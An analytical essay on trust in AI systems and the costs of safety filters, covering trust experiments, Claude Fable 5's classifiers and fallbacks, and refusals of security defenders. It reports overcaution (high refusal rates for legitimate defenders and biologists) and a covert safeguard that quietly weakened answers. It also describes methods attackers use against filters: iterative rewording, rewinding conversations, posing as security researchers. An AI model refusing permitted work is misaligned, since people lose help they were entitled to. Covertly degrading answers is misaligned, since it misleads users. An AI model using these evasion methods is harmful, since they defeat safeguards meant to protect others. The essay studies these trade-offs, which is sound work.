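The two results are compatible. Logg's participants never learned how wrong the algorithm was, whereas Dietvorst's saw its errors one by one. People seem to expect a lot of an algorithm until they see it fail. Logg's participants could also move part of the way towards the advice, while Dietvorst's had to accept or reject the model's forecasts. Logg and colleagues found a weaker preference for algorithms when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts used the algorithm's advice less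 than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Trust also depends on which errors people see. Lees and Lee describe research on "easy errors", in which an aid misses something its user spots at once. Trust falls after such an error even if the aid outperforms the user on harder cases. People rely on an aid more when they see only its overall record alongside their own, not its individual decisions. A silly refusal is an easy error because the user knows the request was harmless. A model that refuses to explain protein might look stupid to its users even if it handles difficult chemistry better than any of them.

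A follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more likely to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. The share of participants who chose to use the model rose from 32% when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged to 76% when they could adjust each one by up to ten points. In a further experiment, a limit of two points worked about as well as a limit of ten, so people seemed to want some control, but not necessarily much.

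Developers can use this finding for safeguards that protect the user, such as a setting that controls which actions an agent may take without asking. It's much less useful for safeguards that protect other people from the user, because a filter against help with weapons is pointless if the person making the request can switch it off. The nearest equivalent for those safeguards is probably a trusted access programme.

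### Repairing trust after a failure

After a failure, a system can try to regain trust by apologizing, explaining, or working properly for a while. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) tested apologies and promises with 319 people in a simulated office evacuation. A robot guide that had made a mistake won back trust if it gave the apology or promise when it next asked the person to follow it, but not if it did so immediately after the mistake.

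Apologies seem to become less effective when a system keeps making mistakes. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes, and compared its apologies, explanations, promises and denials. None fully restored how trustworthy the robot seemed after several mistakes, and denials did worst. Participants continued to rate its ability and integrity lower, which is reasonable if it keeps making mistakes.

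The experiments with current AI systems are smaller or more artificial, but they test something closer to a safeguard. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an AI system visibly catches a human expert's mistake. In the simulation, 157 people played students planning a course schedule with a human advisor. In some versions, the student chose an invalid course and the advisor missed it. Depending on the version, an AI assistant then flagged the problem automatically, the advisor asked the assistant to check, or the advisor found the problem in a rule book. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

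The mistakes still lowered trust in the advisor. On a scale from 1 to 100, trust averaged 84.6 for an error-free advisor working alone and 63.9 for one who made mistakes. When advisors asked the AI assistant to check their work, the averages were 83.3 and 67.3. Making corrections did not significantly raise trust in the assistant, and how the assistant was used did not significantly affect trust in the advisor. Kim and colleagues suggest that a correction shows that the process can recover from mistakes, but also that the expert needed correcting.

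Their comparison can't show how people would have rated an advisor who noticed the invalid course straight away, because in the error-free versions the student chose valid courses and the advisor had nothing to catch. The AI was also always right, and participants never saw its reasoning, so they had little basis for changing their minds about it. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a safeguard will earn trust by making its good catches visible, since participants benefited directly from these catches and their trust in the assistant still didn't increase.

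Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to track people's trust in a chatbot as they worked with it. Fifteen participants used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, while a hidden operator sometimes introduced flaws into its answers or prompted it to correct or explain them. Participants accepted or rejected each answer and rated it. The software combined these responses into a trust score and compared the score with an estimate of how much trust the chatbot deserved.

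The trust score stayed the same after 16 of the 25 flaws that the team recorded. A standing message telling people to verify the output had little visible effect. The score didn't change in 21 of the 26 cases where the software judged that someone trusted the chatbot too much and showed only this message. Trust rose after five of nine corrections and fell after three, perhaps because some corrections revealed flaws that the participant had missed. Trust also rose in seven of ten cases where an explanation added information without making the answer any more correct, which is a little worrying.

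The numbers are very small, and Ding and colleagues didn't design the study to show cause and effect. Accepting or rejecting an answer made up about 85% of the trust score, so the score measured reliance more than trust. The estimate of how much trust the chatbot deserved started from a general benchmark score of 0.925, whatever the task, so every session began with the software classifying the participant as trusting the chatbot too little. The study is better evidence that warnings can go unheeded than that any particular repair works.

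Renewed good performance can slowly restore some trust, at least between AI systems. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) studied how language models working in teams come to trust one another. In a survival game, a team of four agents had to assemble a password. Checking a teammate's part cost a coin, and any agent that offered a wrong password was eliminated. Chen controlled one teammate's reliability and counted how often the others paid to check.

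When a teammate was always right, four of the six models made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks than copies with no memory of earlier games. Checking increased again after failures, then declined more slowly than it had with a flawless teammate. The spacing of failures mattered more than their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable teammate after two failures in a row, but 24% after two failures far apart, about the share expected if checks were spread evenly.

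People may not behave this way, although doing so would fit the common impression that a bad launch week hurts a product more than the same errors spread over a year. Chen also found that excessive caution worsened performance. The model that never learned to trust its teammates did worst in every scenario with failures, and 99% of its eliminations came from the game's penalty for failing to offer a password in time.

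### Surveys that show use rising and trust falling

The largest recent survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. The survey treated trust as a willingness to rely on an AI system's output or share information with it, which is close to Mayer and colleagues' definition. In 17 countries that an earlier survey covered in 2022, the share of people who considered AI trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, while the share who were worried about it rose from 49% to 62%.

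Software developers gave similar answers in Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey*, which drew about 49,000 responses. The share who used AI tools or planned to use them rose from 76% to 84% in a year. The share who said they distrusted the accuracy of the tools' output rose from 31% to 46%, while 33% said they trusted it. Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer website for programmers, and its respondents choose to take part, so they may not be typical.

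The best-known question in the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) measures how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life, though the report is often cited as evidence about trust. A person could trust a chatbot completely and still worry that it will take their job. Of the 5,023 American adults Pew surveyed in June 2025, half were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

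All these surveys predate the current models, so the percentages have probably changed. The gap between use and trust needs explaining all the same.

This is partly because reliance doesn't require trust. Mayer and colleagues noted that people may cooperate with someone they don't trust because they have no alternative, like the hospital staff in the earlier example, or because some outside control limits the damage. For instance, an employee whose manager reviews everything has less to fear from a mistake.

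Checking also makes an untrusted tool worth using. Suppose a tool is right 60% of the time, a right answer saves a programmer 30 minutes, and checking each answer takes 10 minutes. The programmer gains an average of 8 minutes per task (0.6 × 30 − 10). If checking takes 20 minutes, the programmer loses an average of 2 minutes per task, and the tool isn't worth using. In this example, faster checking would increase use without any change in trust. The example fits a survey of 410 developers in which even daily users accepted few of an AI tool's suggestions at first, cited in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

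Trust among users can also fall because the mix of users changes. Suppose 50 enthusiasts use a tool and 80% of them trust it. If 50 reluctant colleagues then start using it and 30% of them trust it, the share of users who trust it falls from 80% to 55%, although nobody has changed their mind. This may explain some of the fall among developers. It can't explain the fall in the 17 countries, because that survey included people who didn't use AI.

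A more hopeful possibility is that people have seen more errors and adjusted sensibly. If so, their lower trust would be better calibrated, and developers shouldn't try to reverse it. But the Melbourne survey also found that 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These people report wariness about AI in general but don't check the answers they get. Similarly, participants in the study by Ding and colleagues mostly carried on as before after a flaw and ignored the warnings. Such distrust may keep people away from useful tools without protecting them when they do use one.

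### How far the experiments apply to deployed systems

The directions of these effects are more likely to carry over to everyday use than their sizes. Lees and Lee make the same point about their own simulator, where a crash has no real consequences. Their drivers also heard extra warnings far more often than drivers do on the road. In a field test covering 49,000 miles, a collision warning sounded about once every 100 miles, and fewer than half of the warnings were false. Trust ratings taken after one session of constant false alarms therefore can't predict ratings after a year with only a few false alarms.

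Experience with automation also affects how much people rely on it. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. Many of the experiments here used students or people recruited online. A professional who loses an hour because a filter wrongly blocks a request has more reason to be angry than a student paid $9 an hour to watch a gauge, but may also understand better why the filter exists.

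Chatbots also do a wider range of tasks than the students' alarm. The alarm did one job, so each false alarm was evidence about that job. A chatbot may write good code but refuse harmless questions about toxins. Perfectly calibrated users would then trust it less only on toxicology, but if users generalise as the students apparently did, one bad refusal could make them less willing to use it for coding too. None of these experiments measured how much a refusal in one subject changes reliance in another.

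Participants in an experiment can't switch to another provider the way customers can, and customers may leave without ever reporting low trust in a survey. More direct evidence comes from whether people reword a request after a system wrongly blocks it, accept a weaker model's answer or cancel their subscription. The companies that run the systems are best placed to collect this evidence.

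## Claude Fable 5: filters that also blocked harmless requests

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it knew the filters would block many harmless requests. Independent testers soon measured some of the losses, and Anthropic spent the following months loosening the filters. It explained its reasons for most steps, so outsiders can judge fairly well whether such a wide safety margin was worth the loss in usefulness.

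### One model with two names

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the public, mainly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected companies and security teams could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June Anthropic released a similar model in two versions. Fable 5 is sold for general use and has extra classifiers around it. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those classifiers removed. At first only Glasswing's members could use Mythos 5, but Anthropic promised access for some biomedical researchers within weeks.

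Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. At launch, flagged requests in Anthropic's own apps went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document of test results and disclosures, companies that built Fable into their own software received only a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

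The biology filter was much broader than the filters on Anthropic's earlier models, which blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, partly because it worried about well-funded groups doing risky research and partly because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. This ability could help researchers develop gene therapies, which use such viruses to deliver genes, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at the task, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for it. Anthropic therefore had the filter send most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

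Anthropic openly accepted less precise filters so that it could release the model sooner. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, conceded in an interview for Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) that the filters might block some benign requests at first. She said Anthropic had wanted to make the model safely available "as soon as we could." Anthropic later estimated that waiting for much better filters would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

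That reasoning is better than it may sound to a frustrated biologist. If Anthropic had waited, everyone would have spent the summer with Opus 4.8, which is what biologists mostly got anyway. The wide filter did cause some problems of its own, such as tasks that stopped halfway, but biologists were mostly worse off only in comparison with programmers, who got the better model. Biologists have a stronger complaint if Anthropic could safely have launched with a narrower filter.

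The filters did seem hard to break. Anthropic offered outside testers a reward for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests. The testers found none in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

### What users lost

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* compares the results of three outside tests, all of which found higher rates than Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis runs an index that combines ten tests of economically useful work, Agents' Last Exam gives agents long tasks with checkable results, and Vals AI runs public and private tests.

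| Who measured | What they counted | Share that triggered a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions of all users | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its index | about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | about 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

All four figures can be true, because they describe different mixes of work. Suppose 4% of sessions concern biology or security, and the filters interrupt 95% of those sessions but only 1% of the rest. The overall rate is then about 4.8% (0.04 × 95% + 0.96 × 1%), which fits Anthropic's figure, even though people in those two fields can hardly use the model. These numbers are invented, but Vals AI's result suggests that the real pattern was similar. Tests of AI models contain far more science than ordinary traffic, and science questions caused most of the fallbacks Artificial Analysis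 recorded.

Long tasks contain more text that could trigger the filters. According to Anthropic, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page that mentions a virus can interrupt an unrelated task. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 often switched to Opus 4.8 partway through a task. The test's pass rates don't quite fit the 35%, though. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, 17.6% of those it shared with Opus or handed over, and 22.0% overall. Averaging over all the tasks gives 22.0% only if about 15% of them were shared or handed over, so the testers may have counted refusals and pass rates on different sets of tasks.

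The most striking result came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Vals AI first let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable refused, and the combined score was 93.18%, the second-best of any model. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place. The 37.6-point gap is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus got right, so Fable refused at least that much of the test. It refused at most 44.4%, since it answered the other 55.6% correctly. Yet Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, presumably because very little of it concerns the filtered subjects.

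Both GPQA scores reflect what customers actually received. Users of Anthropic's app got the answers that earned the higher score, while companies that hadn't set up a fallback got no answer to about two in five questions.

The higher score understates what a researcher loses from the fallback, because it comes from exam questions, which Opus 4.8 already answered well. Fable's advantage was larger on long tasks. On those it handled alone in Agents' Last Exam, its pass rate was 22.8%, compared with 15.8% for Opus. A biologist who wanted help with a week-long analysis would therefore lose much more from a fallback than a student who wanted a reaction explained.

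### The safeguard that users couldn't see

At launch, Fable 5 also had the hidden restriction on language-model development, which weakened the model's answers instead of sending requests to another model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the system card's statement that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user." The methods, also quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, included changing the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal activations with "steering vectors" and slightly adjusting its weights.

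Accounts differ on whom Anthropic was targeting. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a limit on using the model for AI research, which some critics took as an attack on AI researchers in general. The system card describes a narrower target: companies developing frontier language models. Its examples of that work are building the pipelines for a model's initial training, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and specialised chips. Anthropic wrote that most AI research should be unaffected. A separate, visible filter covered distillation. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

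Anthropic said it imposed the restriction to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic calls the restriction a "competitive use" safeguard, so it's reasonable to suspect a commercial motive as well.

Objections began within hours, and Goldman collected several. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to tools for his work in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. He argued that the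 frontier would therefore advance anyway and power would become more concentrated.

Howard's objection applies equally to a visible restriction, whereas Lambert's is partly about concealment. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep rivals from building frontier models with Fable, even if some were competitive, but he considered hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

The next day, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune, "we apologize for not getting the balance right," and the company announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about biology did. It revised the system card to match on 11 June. Anthropic kept the restriction and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

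A serious argument for hiding a safeguard is that an attacker who sees a block learns that a particular wording failed, and can keep changing it until something works. Anthropic tested its cybersecurity filter against this tactic. An automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a simple hacking task, and it rewound or restarted the conversation whenever the filter blocked it. This search is much less efficient when the attacker can't tell whether the filter has acted. A rival company can also switch to another model at once if it sees a block, but may waste days if it gets a quietly weakened answer instead.

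However, honest users need the same information. Someone who doesn't know that a filter acted can't report the mistake, and Anthropic uses such reports to narrow its filters. The engineer may also waste those days. A rival with access to several models can notice more easily than most users that one is performing oddly.

When users get a poor answer, how strongly they should suspect a hidden safeguard depends on their work. Suppose 3% of Fable's answers are poor for other reasons. If the safeguard weakens a further 0.03%, it causes about one in a hundred of the poor answers across all users. But for an engineer who builds training systems and has 30% of requests flagged, it would cause more than nine in ten. Engineers could not tell which situation they were in, so even those the filter never affected had some reason to suspect it.

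A developer can keep some of the benefit of secrecy without misleading users about the answer. A bank tells a customer that a card payment failed, but it needn't say which rule flagged the payment. Anthropic could likewise tell users about each block while keeping the classifier's exact rules secret.

### What Anthropic loosened

US export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models later in June, and it brought Fable 5 back with a retrained classifier. The main change to the biology filter came in early August, when Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag and described harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People could now get Fable's help with interpreting lab results, understanding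 symptoms and learning biology, and doctors could use it for more clinical tasks.

The fall also shows how wide the margin had been. If the new rules allow the right requests, roughly 85% of the original biology fallbacks were unnecessary. That estimate depends on what Anthropic counted, because in September it described the improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions are equivalent only if such questions caused nearly all the fallbacks.

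Anthropic published less about false negatives. It said that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no false-negative rate. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones and how much from accepting more risk.

The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported more practical complaints from some users, including that sessions had stopped mid-task, and said the overblocking had become a running joke. Even after the update, one observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

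Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity filter in September with the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports the improvement using two different measures: 60% fewer false positives, and about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allowed Fable to look for software flaws, though not to write the code that exploits them. Earlier blocks on looking for flaws weren't classifier errors, because Anthropic prohibited it at the time. Counting them as false positives makes the technical improvement look larger than it was, although the difference probably doesn't matter to programmers who can now do their work.

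The cybersecurity filter may still make the most mistakes. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and language-model development filters block before the answer begins, but not for those that its cybersecurity filter blocks at that stage. Anthropic says it charges for the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

The August update changed little for professional biologists. Anthropic's solution for them is trusted access. In June, it expected some researchers to join within weeks, but it did not announce that it had enrolled its first participants until 27 August, eleven weeks after the launch. Everyone else working in biology and chemistry was still limited to Opus models at that point.

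The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives vetted researchers Mythos with looser biology filters and leaves the other safeguards in place. In September it had enrolled only its first participants. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more, including some abroad. With the current version, Mythos 5.2, life scientists can apply through the programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

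The general public now uses Fable 5.2, which still has filters on the same broad subjects. Anthropic lists what they cover:

| Subject | What the filters still catch | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Building exploits, malware or attack tools | An answer from Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Many dual-use questions, including virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design | An answer from Opus 5 |
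| Developing frontier language models | Large-scale training systems, chip design and low-level code for some unusual chips | An answer from Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Attempts to expose its summarised thinking | A refusal |

Users can now turn off automatic fallback. If a request is then blocked, the conversation pauses and they can edit the request. Anthropic tells people to expect frequent fallbacks in cybersecurity, even though Fable can help with routine tasks.

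Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the filters still lower performance on a mixed set of tasks. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 now scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Anthropic ran both comparisons. They use different tests, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the filters' effect has shrunk. The comparisons also provide little information about the blocked subjects. For protein design, Anthropic publishes a score for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2.

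### The dispute over biology

Anthropic's advertising made the biology block harder to accept. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that its scientists preferred the model's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. The public couldn't use Fable for either kind of work. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported both the drug discovery claims and the backlash over rerouted questions. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, mocked the restrictions: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you."

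The harshest critics question the danger as well as the filter. The blogger cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, accuses the company of making strong claims about biological risk with little public evidence of its competence in biology. On this view, the harm goes beyond blocked answers, because alarming claims invite regulation that could slow the search for new treatments everywhere, even at laboratories that use other models.

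Much of Anthropic's evidence comes from small studies that rely on expert judgement. In a weapons scenario run for the system card, seven chemists with doctorates who used the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet. In a separate exercise, biological defence specialists used the model to plan catastrophic attacks and rated the results as largely feasible, but they were grading their own plans. The testers also found weaknesses in the model, including arithmetic errors, overconfident figures and difficulty producing new ideas.

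Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 couldn't replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than it had been for earlier models. Anthropic thought the model could probably help a well-funded expert team work faster and make the team more likely to succeed.

Outside reviewers also want better evidence, though not because they think the filters are too strict. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examines the later Mythos 5.1, criticises Anthropic for relying largely on subjective evidence and for disclosing no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. It also recommends giving the model more computing power during tests, which could reveal greater abilities. The weak evidence therefore supports the critics of the block less than they suggest, because the danger could be larger than Anthropic thinks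 as well as smaller.

The biosecurity group SecureBio reports in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that leading models' scores on biological tasks keep rising. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family, but only because their safeguards refuse risky tasks. These results give some independent support to Anthropic's view that capabilities are growing, but they don't show how much those capabilities would help someone make a weapon.

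Anthropic's most convincing argument is still that a request alone doesn't reveal intent. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such research can be legitimate, but Anthropic couldn't establish whether this project was. It closed the accounts of several researchers because they were doing sensitive work while disguising their location or purpose.

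The case supports trusted access equally well, because Anthropic acted on information about the users, such as signs that they were hiding their locations. A programme that checks people's identities and work starts with much of this information.

It is also unclear how much harm the filter prevents. In its August explanation, Anthropic pointed to a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. But Anthropic acknowledged in its system card that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unfiltered abilities, for instance by stealing the model, though it didn't think such states were prioritising this. The filter is more useful against groups that have money and scientific training but can't steal a model, and it makes misuse harder even for a state that would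 rather not attempt a theft.

The block also matters less if the fallback model is nearly as good. In Anthropic's test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. If other biological skills are as close, keeping people on Opus models withholds little from either honest or malicious researchers. Opus would then need strong filters too, and Anthropic does put safeguards on it. Biologists may find that the next Opus blocks more of their work, even if they never wanted Fable.

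For now, how much the block hinders researchers depends heavily on whether they can get an exemption. A researcher at a vetted American company may lose only the time it takes to apply, while one at a small university abroad may do equally harmless work but have no way to prove that to Anthropic. A wider exemption programme would reduce this burden without changing the filter for anyone else, but Anthropic would have to check many more people, and anyone it wrongly approved would have the abilities the filter is meant to withhold.

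## Security teams refused help by AI models

In July 2026, AI agents broke into some of the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a large website for sharing AI models. Its security staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, and they wanted language models to do most of the reading. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack material.

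The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which kept the attackers' data and the credentials inside the company. The model helped them reconstruct the attack, identify which credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

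The block probably did Hugging Face little harm, because few companies know more about running open-weight models. A hospital or a small shop might have had no alternative. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

### Requests from a defence competition

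In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models refuse to help defenders. They studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which US student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The responses came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

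The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The highest refusal rates were 43.8% for hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. The models refused no requests about log analysis, the job that Hugging Face couldn't get done. The students may have asked mostly about how to search logs, whereas Hugging Face submitted the attackers' actual commands.

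These rates are rough, because software counted the refusals by searching for stock phrases. Three of the researchers read 200 responses and found refusals in 35% of them, while the software had flagged 50%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but that doesn't follow, because the sample must have contained a far higher share of flagged responses than the full set, where the software flagged only 12.2%. The two sample percentages and the reported 80% agreement between the researchers and the software imply that about 35 of the 100 flagged responses weren't refusals and about five of the 100 others were. If the same error rates hold for the full set, the true refusal rate is still about 12%, but the software often flagged the wrong responses.

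The rates for particular tasks are less reliable than the overall rate. For example, the software counted any response containing "potentially malicious" as a refusal, and a helpful answer about malware could easily contain those words.

The models refused more often when students said they had permission, for example by writing that they were on the "blue team", the defending side. They refused 21.8% of these prompts and 11.6% of the rest. After the researchers rewrote the refused prompts to remove such statements, the refusal rate for this group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

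The statements themselves probably didn't cause all of this difference. The published rates imply that only about 140 prompts contained one, and that about 30 of those were refused. The software also counted the word "pentest", meaning an authorised attack on a system, as a sign of permission, so these students may have been asking for riskier help than the others. One refused prompt was for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Rewriting only the refused prompts also exaggerates the effect, since a model may answer the same prompt on a second attempt. The study is good evidence that stating one's authorisation didn't help much, but weaker evidence that it made refusals more likely.

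All three models are now old, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

### Why models can't take a user's word

Anyone can claim to be authorised, and a model can't check the claim. Campbell and colleagues note that attackers often pose as security researchers to get past safeguards, and suggest that models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign.

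This suspicion can be reasonable. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help testing whether a software flaw is exploitable, and 100 of them are attackers. If models accepted statements of authorisation, every attacker would include one, while perhaps half of the 900 honest users would. The statement would then come from 450 honest users and 100 attackers, so a request containing it would have an 18% chance of being harmful, compared with 10% for all requests. If models treated the statement as a warning sign instead, attackers would leave it out, so in either case it would be a poor guide to who is honest.

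An honest user may have permission to test one server but not another, so knowing who the user is doesn't show whether a test is authorized. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), a German trade report, points out that Anthropic's usage policy lets people do security research on their own systems, but that the company's filter can't determine who owns a project.

### Checking the account instead of the prompt

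Trusted access programmes try to solve this problem by collecting evidence about users before they make a request. OpenAI launched one in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*) and acknowledged that its restrictions had caused friction for people working in good faith.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." At the time, Anthropic was giving Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

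OpenAI also trained special models for approved users. The first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, refused less and could analyse compiled software without its source code. Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was mainly more permissive rather than more capable, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In OpenAI's example, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a demonstration of a published flaw and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the demonstration, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber would help try it on a live system.

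Each company's programme now has several tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the Blue and Red tiers of the company's Daybreak programme in August. In October, Anthropic merged an earlier Cyber Verification Program with Project Glasswing to form the present programme of the same name, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

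| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Authorised security testing, vulnerability research |
| Defense (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Red Team (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems, building attack tools |
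| Specialized (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their business registration details, and the US government helps vet applicants for the Specialized tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also requires users to have multi-factor authentication and replace access keys at least every seven days, with stricter rules from 15 December. These demands make sense because anyone who stole an approved account would also get its looser safeguards.

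Anthropic and OpenAI have almost swapped positions on access for individuals since April. An independent researcher can now apply for Anthropic's Defense tier, which includes Mythos 5.2. Individuals can also apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, but OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models for them. Looser safeguards on GPT-6.2 require Red, which isn't open to individuals.

OpenAI's most specialised model has the most restricted access. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm flaws while staying within limits set by the researcher. Only a small number of approved customers could use it at its November launch, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

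Both companies warn that approved users may still find legitimate work blocked. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says the looser safeguards are off by default even for approved organisations. An administrator has to enable them, and then anyone signing in to the coding tool Codex through ChatGPT must switch them on as well. During an incident, a team could easily mistake a missed setting for a refusal.

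### Who gets in, and how quickly

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's programme page gives the number of members or the share of applicants rejected. OpenAI's figure of "thousands" of individuals was the number it planned to admit. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that Glasswing started with about 50 organisations in April and that Anthropic then announced an expansion to roughly 200.

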